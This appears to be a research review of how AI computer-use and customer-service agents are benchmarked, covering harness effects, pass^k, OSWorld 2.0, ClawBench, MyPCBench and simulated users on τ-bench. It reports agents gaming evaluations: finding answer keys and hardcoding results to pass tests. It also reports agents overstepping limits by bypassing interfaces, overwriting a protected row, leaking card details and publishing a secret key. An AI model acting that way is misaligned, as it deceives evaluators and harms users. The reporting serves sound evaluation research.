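Even when the grader's final verdict is right, the log may show that the agent took a shortcut or did something a user would not accept. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, science, customer service and web use, completing 21,730 runs on shared testing software for about $40,000. Before this study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models on the same harness, so published comparisons often mixed differences between models with differences between harnesses. Much of the work is text-only, but some of the web agents read screenshots.

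The team then used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search logs for specified behaviour. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the answer key, either in a research paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results straight into their code to pass the tests. The team also found that a harness supplied with τ-bench included benchmark tasks among its worked examples, and had to discard the runs it had already paid for with that harness. People checked a sample of what Docent flagged, which could catch false alarms but not cases Docent missed, so the agent may have found the answer key in more than eight runs.

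Reading logs also helps evaluators distinguish failures that get the same score. In the flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's card details both get zero, though only the second has harmed anyone. An employee would much rather have a half-finished expense claim than one charged to a client's account. A success rate doesn't reflect that preference, so anyone testing agents for such work needs to count harmful actions separately.

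Faulty environments also appear to be common in the logs. On three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Dong and colleagues attribute only 4.7% of failures to broken tasks, but the two figures are compatible because an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail through its own mistake.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

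Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the web tasks of Online Mind2Web with Browser-Use, a browser automation tool, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A ranking of the models would therefore depend partly on the choice of harness. Harnesses written for a particular benchmark also beat a general-purpose one running the same model in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark of reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Someone who buys a general-purpose agent shouldn't expect it to match a score from a specialised harness.

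Evaluators also choose the reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates for itself before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. In 36 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 40% of the time. The comparisons also used 2025 models, and the higher setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, or perhaps 3,000 words. The result is a reason not to assume that more effort helps, but it is weak evidence that more effort lowers accuracy.

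MacAgentBench most clearly measures how the harness affects computer use, because it runs the same models in three harnesses on the same 676 tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The plain harness provides screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 adds separate modules for planning, reviewing progress and writing code. A growing number of people leave the third harness, OpenClaw, running around the clock on a Mac Mini. It adds a command line, memory, web search and a library of skills, which are ready-made instructions for common chores, such as adding a reminder through a command-line tool.

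| Model | Harness | All tasks | Tasks with a matching skill | Tasks without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 39.2% | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AgentS3 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 89.4% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 58.4% | 67.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | AgentS3 | 58.9% | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 60.7% | 77.9% | 33.8% |

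Moving from the plain harness to OpenClaw adds 34.5 points to Claude's score but only 2.3 to GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 leads by 19 points in the plain harness but trails by 13 in OpenClaw, so a buyer could not tell from either result which model is better without knowing which harness was used.

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its skills. The GPT-5.4 figures fit this well: OpenClaw is about 10 points ahead of the plain harness where a skill matches the task and about 12 behind where none does. Claude, however, still scored 29 points higher in OpenClaw than in the plain harness on tasks without a skill. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reported that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on these tasks, but with Claude it lost only its lead over AgentS3, which uses no skills. OpenClaw did fall below the plain harness for five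 of the eight models tested in both. However, two of the five couldn't produce commands in the format OpenClaw requires and scored zero on everything, and a third was behind by only 0.6 points.

Skills explain why OpenClaw outperforms AgentS3, while access to code and scripting probably explains much of the improvement both give Claude. For a firm whose expense system has no matching skill, the most relevant results are in the last column of the table, where the best is 48.8%. Those tasks may also be inherently harder, since the plain agent, which has no skills, does much worse on them too.

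Extra tools don't always help an agent, even when it uses them. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images while answering questions about them. When asked what a glove in a street-food photo was made of, one agent ran code that only redisplayed the original photo. A model with no tools answered correctly at once.

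Guo and colleagues compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a model trained on similar material to reason about images in words alone. At least one of these two alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. Using two alternatives allows two chances at each problem, which raises the overlap somewhat. The models are also fairly small and were answering questions about single images. Their tools mostly let them look again at an image they already had, whereas OpenClaw's tools let Claude reach files and application data that it would otherwise have had to reach by clicking. In both cases, the evaluator has to run the agent without the tool to measure how much the tool helps.

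### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The 73.7% for Claude in OpenClaw is a rate for single attempts. Two other measures describe what happens over several. Pass@$k$ is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^$k$ is the share that it completes in all $k$. If the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, their expected values over $N$ tasks are

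$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

With one attempt, pass@$k$ and pass^$k$ both equal the ordinary success rate. As $k$ grows, pass@$k$ rises and pass^$k$ falls, and how quickly they diverge depends on how evenly the failures are spread over the tasks.

Claude in OpenClaw solves 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and 58.6% in all four (pass^4). If every task had the same 73.7% chance of success, these figures would be $1 - 0.263^4$, or 99.5%, and $0.737^4$, or 29.5%. Far more tasks therefore succeed every time or fail every time than a uniform success rate would predict.

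All the four-attempt percentages that Fu and colleagues report correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169. They built the 676 tasks by writing 169 originals and making four variants of each, with new names, dates or file contents and different wording. The "four attempts" are therefore probably one attempt at each variant, though the paper doesn't put it that way. On that reading, the percentages convert into counts:

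| Result over four attempts | Reported | Expected if every task had a 73.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds every time | 99 tasks | 50 |
| Succeeds sometimes | 45 tasks | 118 |
| Never succeeds | 25 tasks | 1 |

The 25 tasks that never succeed account for 100 of the agent's 178 failures.

Pass@4 alone can hide large differences in consistency. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4's pass@4 is 82.8%, close to Claude's 85.2%, but its pass^4 is 38.5%. Relying on pass@4 also means assuming that someone can tell which attempt worked and discard the others. This is reasonable for code with good tests, but four attempts at filing an expense claim might leave four claims in the ledger.

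For an employee who gives an agent the same chore every week, pass^$k$ is the more relevant measure. The variants imitate her situation fairly well, because each week brings a new receipt with a new amount and date. She can learn little about her own chore from the overall 73.7%, since the agent may nearly always succeed at that chore or never succeed. She can learn more from a trial run because, going by the counts above, if one variant of a task succeeds, another variant of the same task succeeds about 90% of the time.

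She would still need more than a few trials before leaving the agent unattended. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, four successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. An agent that fails at a chore one time in ten will often pass four trials and then fail about five times a year.

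## Broader and more realistic task suites

OSWorld's tasks are short, its accounts are nearly empty and its instructions are complete, and even perfect grading would not change that. Since 2025, several research groups have built suites that are more like real computer use. How realistic each suite is depends on where its tasks come from, what environment the agent works in, and what counts as success.

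### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released *OSWorld 2.0*, which replaces the original benchmark's two-minute tasks with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 for agents on the original.

One task is a much harder version of the lunch receipt example. The agent must file a travel claim in an old reimbursement portal, following a PDF that explains the account codes and required documents. The receipts are in an email inbox, the matching charges are in a bank account, and the employee's details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

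To make such tasks repeatable, XLANG Lab built replicas of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and filled them with consistent records. Software delivers the new messages on cue, and a language model simulates the user, answering the agent's questions from a short list of facts. The original OSWorld had none of this. Still, only ten of the new tasks change while the agent is working, and only six are tagged as needing the agent to consult the user.

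The paper's introduction says the tasks come from professional scenarios found through expert interviews and research by trained annotators, but the annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. The annotators were a small internal team who learned each field from YouTube tutorials, documentation and the software itself, and took ideas from Reddit and their own work. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to scale, and questionnaires produced few usable ones. Many of the tasks therefore reflect a careful outsider's idea of what a job involves.

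XLANG Lab also tried having a language model propose tasks, but the proposals had unrealistic files and combined unrelated steps. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), however, started with scenarios from a language model for its 100 tasks, which mix documents, images, audio and video. Two doctoral students then spent about a month collecting realistic cases and files, and the team discarded roughly two-thirds of this material. The best model completed 41.0% of the final tasks, and people completed 94.0%.

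OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Scripts do most of the checking. A language model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people also worked through every task from start to finish, and XLANG Lab searched agents' runs for loopholes. For example, if a task requires the shortest walking route but the script checks only the waypoints, an agent could earn credit for a driving route.

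### Full completion and partial credit

The best results at release came from agents that could send several actions at once:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

A completion rate near 20% on 108 tasks has a standard error of almost four percentage points, so the benchmark doesn't clearly separate the two Claude models. Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $350 per finished task for Opus 4.8 and just under $200 for each of the other two.

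The two scores are easy to relate. If $F$ is the share of tasks the agent fully completes and $u$ is the average credit it earns on the rest, the partial-credit score is

$$P = F + (1-F)\,u$$

$u$ is 43% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GPT-5.5. The two models get about equally far on the tasks they don't finish, so Opus leads because it finishes more tasks. That lead would matter to an employee, because a claim with every field right except the bank details could earn nearly full credit and still not get her paid.

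OpenAI has since reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this score includes partial credit and covers an offline set of tasks. The closest June figure is therefore the partial-credit score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% completion rate, though the comparison is rough because the June score covers all 108 tasks. Astra's score could reflect any completion rate from zero to 72.6%. If Astra averaged 43% credit on its unfinished tasks, as Opus 4.8 did, it would have completed about 52% of the tasks.

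### How agents fail on long tasks

XLANG Lab found that agents could usually click and write code well enough, but lost track of the task. In one purchasing task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the choice of vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed a colleague's approval.

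Other failures came from timing, missing knowledge or failure to ask the user for information. On a travel site, a pop-up kept moving, so the agent clicked where the close button had been in its last screenshot and missed. Agents rebuilding a bracket from an engineering drawing produced plausible parts with the wrong geometry. Weaker agents submitted an application for exchange visitors to the United States without financial evidence when they could have asked the user for it.

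Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. This fits the earlier audit by Dong and colleagues, in which the largest group of genuine failures came from not checking or not noticing feedback.

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, while none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length finished any that take more than 163 minutes. But 44.4% of tasks that take a person less than half an hour were still hard for agents, meaning the models tested averaged less than 30% partial credit on each. Human working time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, because things people do without thinking, such as closing a moving pop-up, can be hard for agents.

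Neither score measures the harm an agent does while working on a task. XLANG Lab checked for side effects separately on some tasks. One agent published a project with a secret access key still in one of its files. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when 398 MB of space was left. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for example by pulling hidden data out of a web page. An employer might forbid such workarounds in its own payment system, and an agent that depends on them would then do worse than its score suggests.

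### Live websites

XLANG Lab used replicas partly to avoid the redesigns and bot checks of real websites. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept those obstacles and tested agents on 144 live sites with 153 tasks, such as buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Participants listed websites they regularly use and proposed tasks that involve submitting information, which annotators then turned into exact instructions. These tasks are closer to real demand than a research team's own ideas, although the participants were suggesting test items rather than delegating work they needed done.

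To prevent real purchases, a human annotator first goes through each task and identifies the network request that would make it final, such as the one a browser sends when a customer presses "Place Order". The annotator records the request's address, type and required fields. During the test, software monitors the agent's browser traffic, saves the contents of any matching request and blocks it before it reaches the shop. Everything up to that point happens on the real site, and the saved request shows what the agent was about to order.

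ClawBench's software blocked the right request in every human run and did not interfere with ordinary browsing. An agent could still cause a side effect by a route no person took, which Zhang and colleagues don't claim to prevent. They left out tasks with several irreversible steps, payments they couldn't intercept safely, and sites that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID check. The benchmark therefore excludes many of the tasks where a mistake would harm a user most.

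In the April 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks, Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. All eight models tested failed the same 68 tasks. Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with the same models' much higher scores on OSWorld, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, and some agents failed because a site blocked them as bots.

In ClawBench, six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step and then stopped, which the benchmark generally counts as a failure. But OpenAI tells developers to have agents ask for confirmation just before a payment, and ClawBench has no user to confirm, so some of these failures might be correct behaviour in a product.

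The grading is also much more reliable for Sonnet's runs than for GPT-5.4's. The grader, which compares each run with the human one, is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that came first. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. However, two graders who each fail nearly every run will agree most of the time by chance. The percentages imply that the grader passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same run. Passing runs at random at those rates would have produced about 86% agreement. For Sonnet, the same arithmetic implies that the grader passed 51 runs, the reviewers passed 53, and 47 of those were the same runs. Sonnet's 33.3% pass rate is therefore much more trustworthy than GPT-5.4's 6.5%.

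### A simulated personal history

ClawBench starts each run with a fresh browser profile, so it is poorly suited to a request such as "order my usual". *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a Linux desktop belonging to one fictional person, Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*. He is already logged in to 17 imitation web services and has a history of 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails and 402 food deliveries. The records agree across services. For example, a trip to Philadelphia appears in a room booking, bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and messages.

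Jang and colleagues drew their tasks from 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased use cases from the Discord server for OpenClaw users. They removed near-duplicates, requests that no virtual machine could carry out ("call my mom") and requests that needed other apps. They rewrote the rest as 184 tasks based on Michael's life. These tasks began as requests from people who use agents, which is an advantage over tasks that annotators make up. Still, enthusiasts who post on Discord are not typical computer users, and removing near-duplicates also removes evidence of which requests are common.

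Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the tasks and scored 81.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 fully completed 29.3% and scored 54.1% with partial credit. Opus's completion rate fell from 66% on tasks in a single app to 36% on tasks in seven or more. Of the eleven tasks that ask the agent to infer a habit, such as how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries, Opus completed nine and GPT-5.5 completed five. The most common failures were stopping too early and skipping an app that the task required.

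A small Google model grades each task on an average of 6.5 criteria, using the screenshots and the agent's actions. Jang and colleagues took this method from an earlier benchmark, which had checked it against human judgments. Because Michael Scott is famous, a model may have learned from its training data that Pam Beesly is his colleague, an advantage it wouldn't have with an ordinary user. The benchmark also has only one user, so it can't show how much results vary between people with different habits and messier records.

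### Tasks organised by what people do

To build *OS-MAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with what people use computers for. They adapted statistics on mobile apps to the desktop, combined them with an OECD database on the use of information technology, and identified six areas, from work to entertainment, with 45 scenarios. They also sorted their 416 tasks by how much the agent must handle alone. The lowest level is carrying out single operations that the user specifies, and the highest one tested is coordinating a job across several applications.

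The best agent completed 11.5% of the tasks, and people completed 71.9%. The agents are from 2025, so the overall figure is outdated, but the breakdown by level shows where they struggled. UI-TARS-72B, which had nearly the same total as the best agent, completed 48% of tasks at the lowest level and 14%, 1% and 0% at the next three. People's success rate fell less, from 96.0% to 59.5%.

OS-MAP bases its categories on data about user demand, but Chen and colleagues took most of the tasks from the first OSWorld and relabelled them (the paper gives the number as both 255 and 296). The overall score counts every task equally, regardless of how much people use their computers for each purpose. The suite also leaves out tasks that depend on real accounts, because other researchers couldn't reproduce them.

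*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took all 233 of its tasks from 22 existing benchmarks and sorted them by whether the input is text or multimodal, and by whether the work takes one step, several steps, or several steps with tools. All 42 models ran in the same harness. GPT-5.5 had the top score on single-step multimodal tasks, 90.0%, but scored only 42.4% on multimodal tasks with tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.0% and 67.6% on the same tasks, respectively. A buyer who looked only at an overall average would miss this difference.

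The OmniStepBench paper calls its benchmark deployment-aware because it reports cost and separates types of work. The paper has no new evidence about what users want, and the benchmark's developers removed single-step tasks that a mid-sized model always solved, so the scores don't reflect everyday difficulty. Several of the developers work for Xiaomi, whose models do well in the paper's comparison of accuracy and cost. Their audit of the grading is still useful. They cancelled 143 positive scores, equal to about 1.6% of the number of runs, because nothing the agent had done supported them. In some cases, a language model had awarded points for empty output.

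*ShellBench* (2026) grades safety as well as correctness on 100 everyday tasks. Two senior reviewers had to accept each task independently. Its makers drew on more than ten million anonymised interactions with agents, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The test environment contains receipts, chats, outdated information and phishing attempts. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, 79.5% of attempts failed to allow for a child who needed picking up from school.

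GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ShellBench, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three of its identical runs. It beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi and lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. UA.News points out that ShellBench did not test the proprietary software of several consumer products, so users of those products may get different results.

### One grocery order in three settings

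Suppose someone photographs a shopping list and types "Order these, and my usual coffee."

In a replica such as MyPCBench, the agent can find the coffee among Michael's past orders and fill a cart in an imitation of the grocery service Instacart, which has seven stores and 109 products. The evaluator knows which coffee is correct, and can run the task fifty times from the same starting point or replace the photo with typed text to measure how much the agent's vision matters. However, the replica runs out of stock only if its makers programmed it to, and it doesn't show how a real shop treats automated visitors.

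On a live site, the agent sees today's products and prices, and may encounter a pop-up or a bot check. If the evaluator blocks the final request, as ClawBench does, she can see what the agent would have bought without paying for it. But a new test account has no past orders to show which coffee is the user's usual one, so she has to drop that part of the request or specify the coffee. The test also ends before the shop can decline the card or substitute another brand.

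Testing with a user's own account can expose problems that the other two versions don't contain. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, gave OpenAI's agent a picture of his grocery list. It transcribed 15 of the 16 items, missing only the onions, and put those 15 in a cart. At one point it gave up because the grocery chain Harris Teeter sends customers to its parent company's site, kroger.com, to log in, and a safety monitor had blocked that address as irrelevant. A replica that starts with the user already logged in can't reveal this failure.

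Lee tested a 2025 product on four tasks, so his report shows that such failures happen but not how often. Repeating the order hundreds of times in real people's accounts would risk their money and fill their order histories with test purchases. But unlike the other two evaluators, the account holder would know at a glance whether the agent had picked the right coffee.

### Realism and repeatability

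| Suite | Source of tasks | Where the agent works | Main grader | Best full completion in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly trained annotators | Desktop with 31 replica services | Scripts | 20.6% |
| ClawBench | Sites that participants use | 144 live websites | Language model with a human run for comparison | 33.3% |
| MyPCBench | Requests from OpenClaw users | One person's desktop with 17 replica services | Language model with a list of criteria | 55.4% |
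| OS-MAP | Mostly the first OSWorld, sorted by demand | Desktop without real accounts | Scripts | 11.5% |

The last column doesn't rank the suites by difficulty, because each paper tested different models in different harnesses.

A replica website returns to the same state before every run, so evaluators can rule out the website as the cause when an agent's score changes by more than chance. A live shop may redesign its checkout between tests or show two agents different versions of a page. Zhang and colleagues accept that their scores may not be exactly reproducible, but they keep video, screenshots and network traffic from each run so that others can at least check whether the verdict was right. Live tests also cost more to run, which they cite as a limit on how many repeat trials they report.

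Replicas become less realistic over time as the real sites change. XLANG Lab also warns that agents may learn to exploit the peculiarities of its replicas. An evaluator could use a replica to find out what causes failures and how consistent an agent is, and a smaller live sample to check whether the results hold on the real sites. If two agents ran the same live tasks at about the same time, most changes to the sites would affect both, so the comparison between them would be fairly sound even if neither score could be compared with last year's.

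None of these suites includes the real person who made the request. Some of MyPCBench's requests came from real people, but Jang and colleagues reassigned them to a fictional user, Michael Scott, and grade the agent against a list of criteria. When Michael asks what he usually tips, only an answer that matches his history earns credit. A real person might look at the same figure and decide to tip more, or realise that he had meant to ask about restaurants. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 can answer questions, but only from facts written in advance, so its goals never change.

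## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

When a language model plays the user in a test, the agent's score depends partly on how that model behaves. In 2026, two research groups measured this effect by having people play the user instead. Both used τ-bench, a text-only customer-service benchmark, so their results cover how users talk to an agent but not how well it reads a screen.

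### How τ-bench simulates a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent, another language model, never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

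The agent has the shop's policy document and tools for looking up and changing orders. The customer model sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. A script then checks the result in two ways:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

$r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the shop's database matches the only correct final state, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer wanted. For Mei, the database must show a return for the bottle and no other change, and the agent must have mentioned 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that also exchanges the chair gets zero, but an agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm gets full marks, even though the policy requires confirmation.

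This kind of grading only works if each instruction leads to a single outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each task, looked for ambiguities and rewrote the instruction until they found none. This makes the grading reliable, but it also means that the simulated users know exactly what they want, unlike many real customers.

The method spread partly because it is cheap. In 2024 a simulated customer cost about 23 cents per conversation. The simulated customer also words the same request differently each time, which lets evaluators test an agent's consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^$k$ to measure this, counting a task as completed only if the agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in single attempts, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts.

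Later benchmarks extended the design. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the simulated customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support might. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses simulated customers for searches, bookings and cancellations across several kinds of service. Developers also train agents on conversations with simulated users, so oddities in the simulated users can affect the product as well as its benchmark score.

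### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants and 31 language models played customers following the same 165 τ-bench instructions, with GPT-5.2 always as the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 human conversations and showed how much one group of people differs from another.

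The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour. These are some of the larger differences:

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
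| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | Messages that switch to another request | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. People also became curt or accusing when the agent made mistakes, while simulated customers tended to apologise or suggest something else.

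Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in "easy mode". GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a maximum of 77.8%.

The four models that developers had built specifically to imitate people instead produced success rates below the human figure. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training a simulator on real conversations lowers assistants' measured performance because the simulated users are more realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates with their four models to poor instruction following. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

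The gap could be wider for actual customers, because a deployed agent also has to serve the careless ones. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, six of which a human reviewer had accepted.

### Expected calibration error

Average success rates can match even when a simulator is wrong about every kind of task, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, avoided this by adapting expected calibration error, a measure of whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They sort tasks into groups by difficulty and compare success rates within each group:

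$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|s_b^{\text{sim}} - s_b^{\text{human}}\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $s_b$ terms are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. (Seshadri and colleagues weight each group by its share of completed human conversations, which comes to the same thing if every task gets equally many.)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 easier tasks 90% of the time with simulated users and 80% with people. On 40 harder tasks, it succeeds 50% of the time with simulated users and 60% with people. The overall averages, 74% and 72%, differ by only two points, but the calibration error, which weights the size of each group's gap by its share of the tasks, is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10$, or 10 points.

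The larger figure matters to anyone whose mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. If nine in ten of a firm's requests are the harder kind, the results with simulated users predict a success rate of 54%, while those with real users predict 62%.

Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, chance variation also raises the error. Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 8.1 points between batches of people. The simulators' errors ranged from 8.1 to 33.9 points, so the best simulator predicted success rates about as well as another group of people would have.

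### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine the behavioural, outcome and survey comparisons in a score from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, if $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate, they calculate

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of messages and people in 15.3%, so its score for politeness is 47.6. Averaging such scores gives $D_1$ to $D_4$, one for each dimension in the earlier table. The User-Sim Index is

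$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+(1-\text{ECE})\times100+\text{Eval}}{6}$$

with ECE written as a fraction. Eval measures how closely a model's answers to a satisfaction survey match those of the participants.

| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
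| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Success rates (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. More than 40% of its shortfall came from communication style and only about 4% from success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of 31 overall, yet it predicted the agent's success rates as well as people did. It might be a reasonable choice for measuring success rates alone, but not for learning how an agent handles terse, annoyed customers.

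A more capable model isn't reliably a better simulator: Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Telling a model to act more like a person didn't help either. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

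The behavioural scores are also less precise than their decimal places imply, because they rely on word lists and text patterns. The error-reaction score, for example, counts signs of annoyance anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

### Ratings and the automatic reward

Participants filled in a survey after each conversation, and language models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail because its agreement with people was close to average. It rated the experience much more favorably than participants did, scoring the agent higher by 55% of the scale on how human it seemed and by 18% on overall performance. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than participants' ratings.

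τ-bench's own reward agreed poorly with participants too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the link between the reward and people's judgments of success was 0.168. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were also almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

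Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the benchmark that earlier audits had found. Another part comes from different definitions of success. Some participants said the agent couldn't complete their task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. Of those conversations, 81% passed the automatic check. τ-bench counts a correct refusal as a success, even though the customer doesn't get what she asked for.

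But participants can also be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. A customer who reads that her refund is on its way may be satisfied even if the agent has sent it to the wrong card. The database check would catch that mistake, but the survey might not. The survey would catch other problems, such as an agent asking for the same order number four times before getting everything right.

### Hard tasks and easier ones

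Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four tasks. GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded, with three tasks at each level.

The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. Although these averages were close, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

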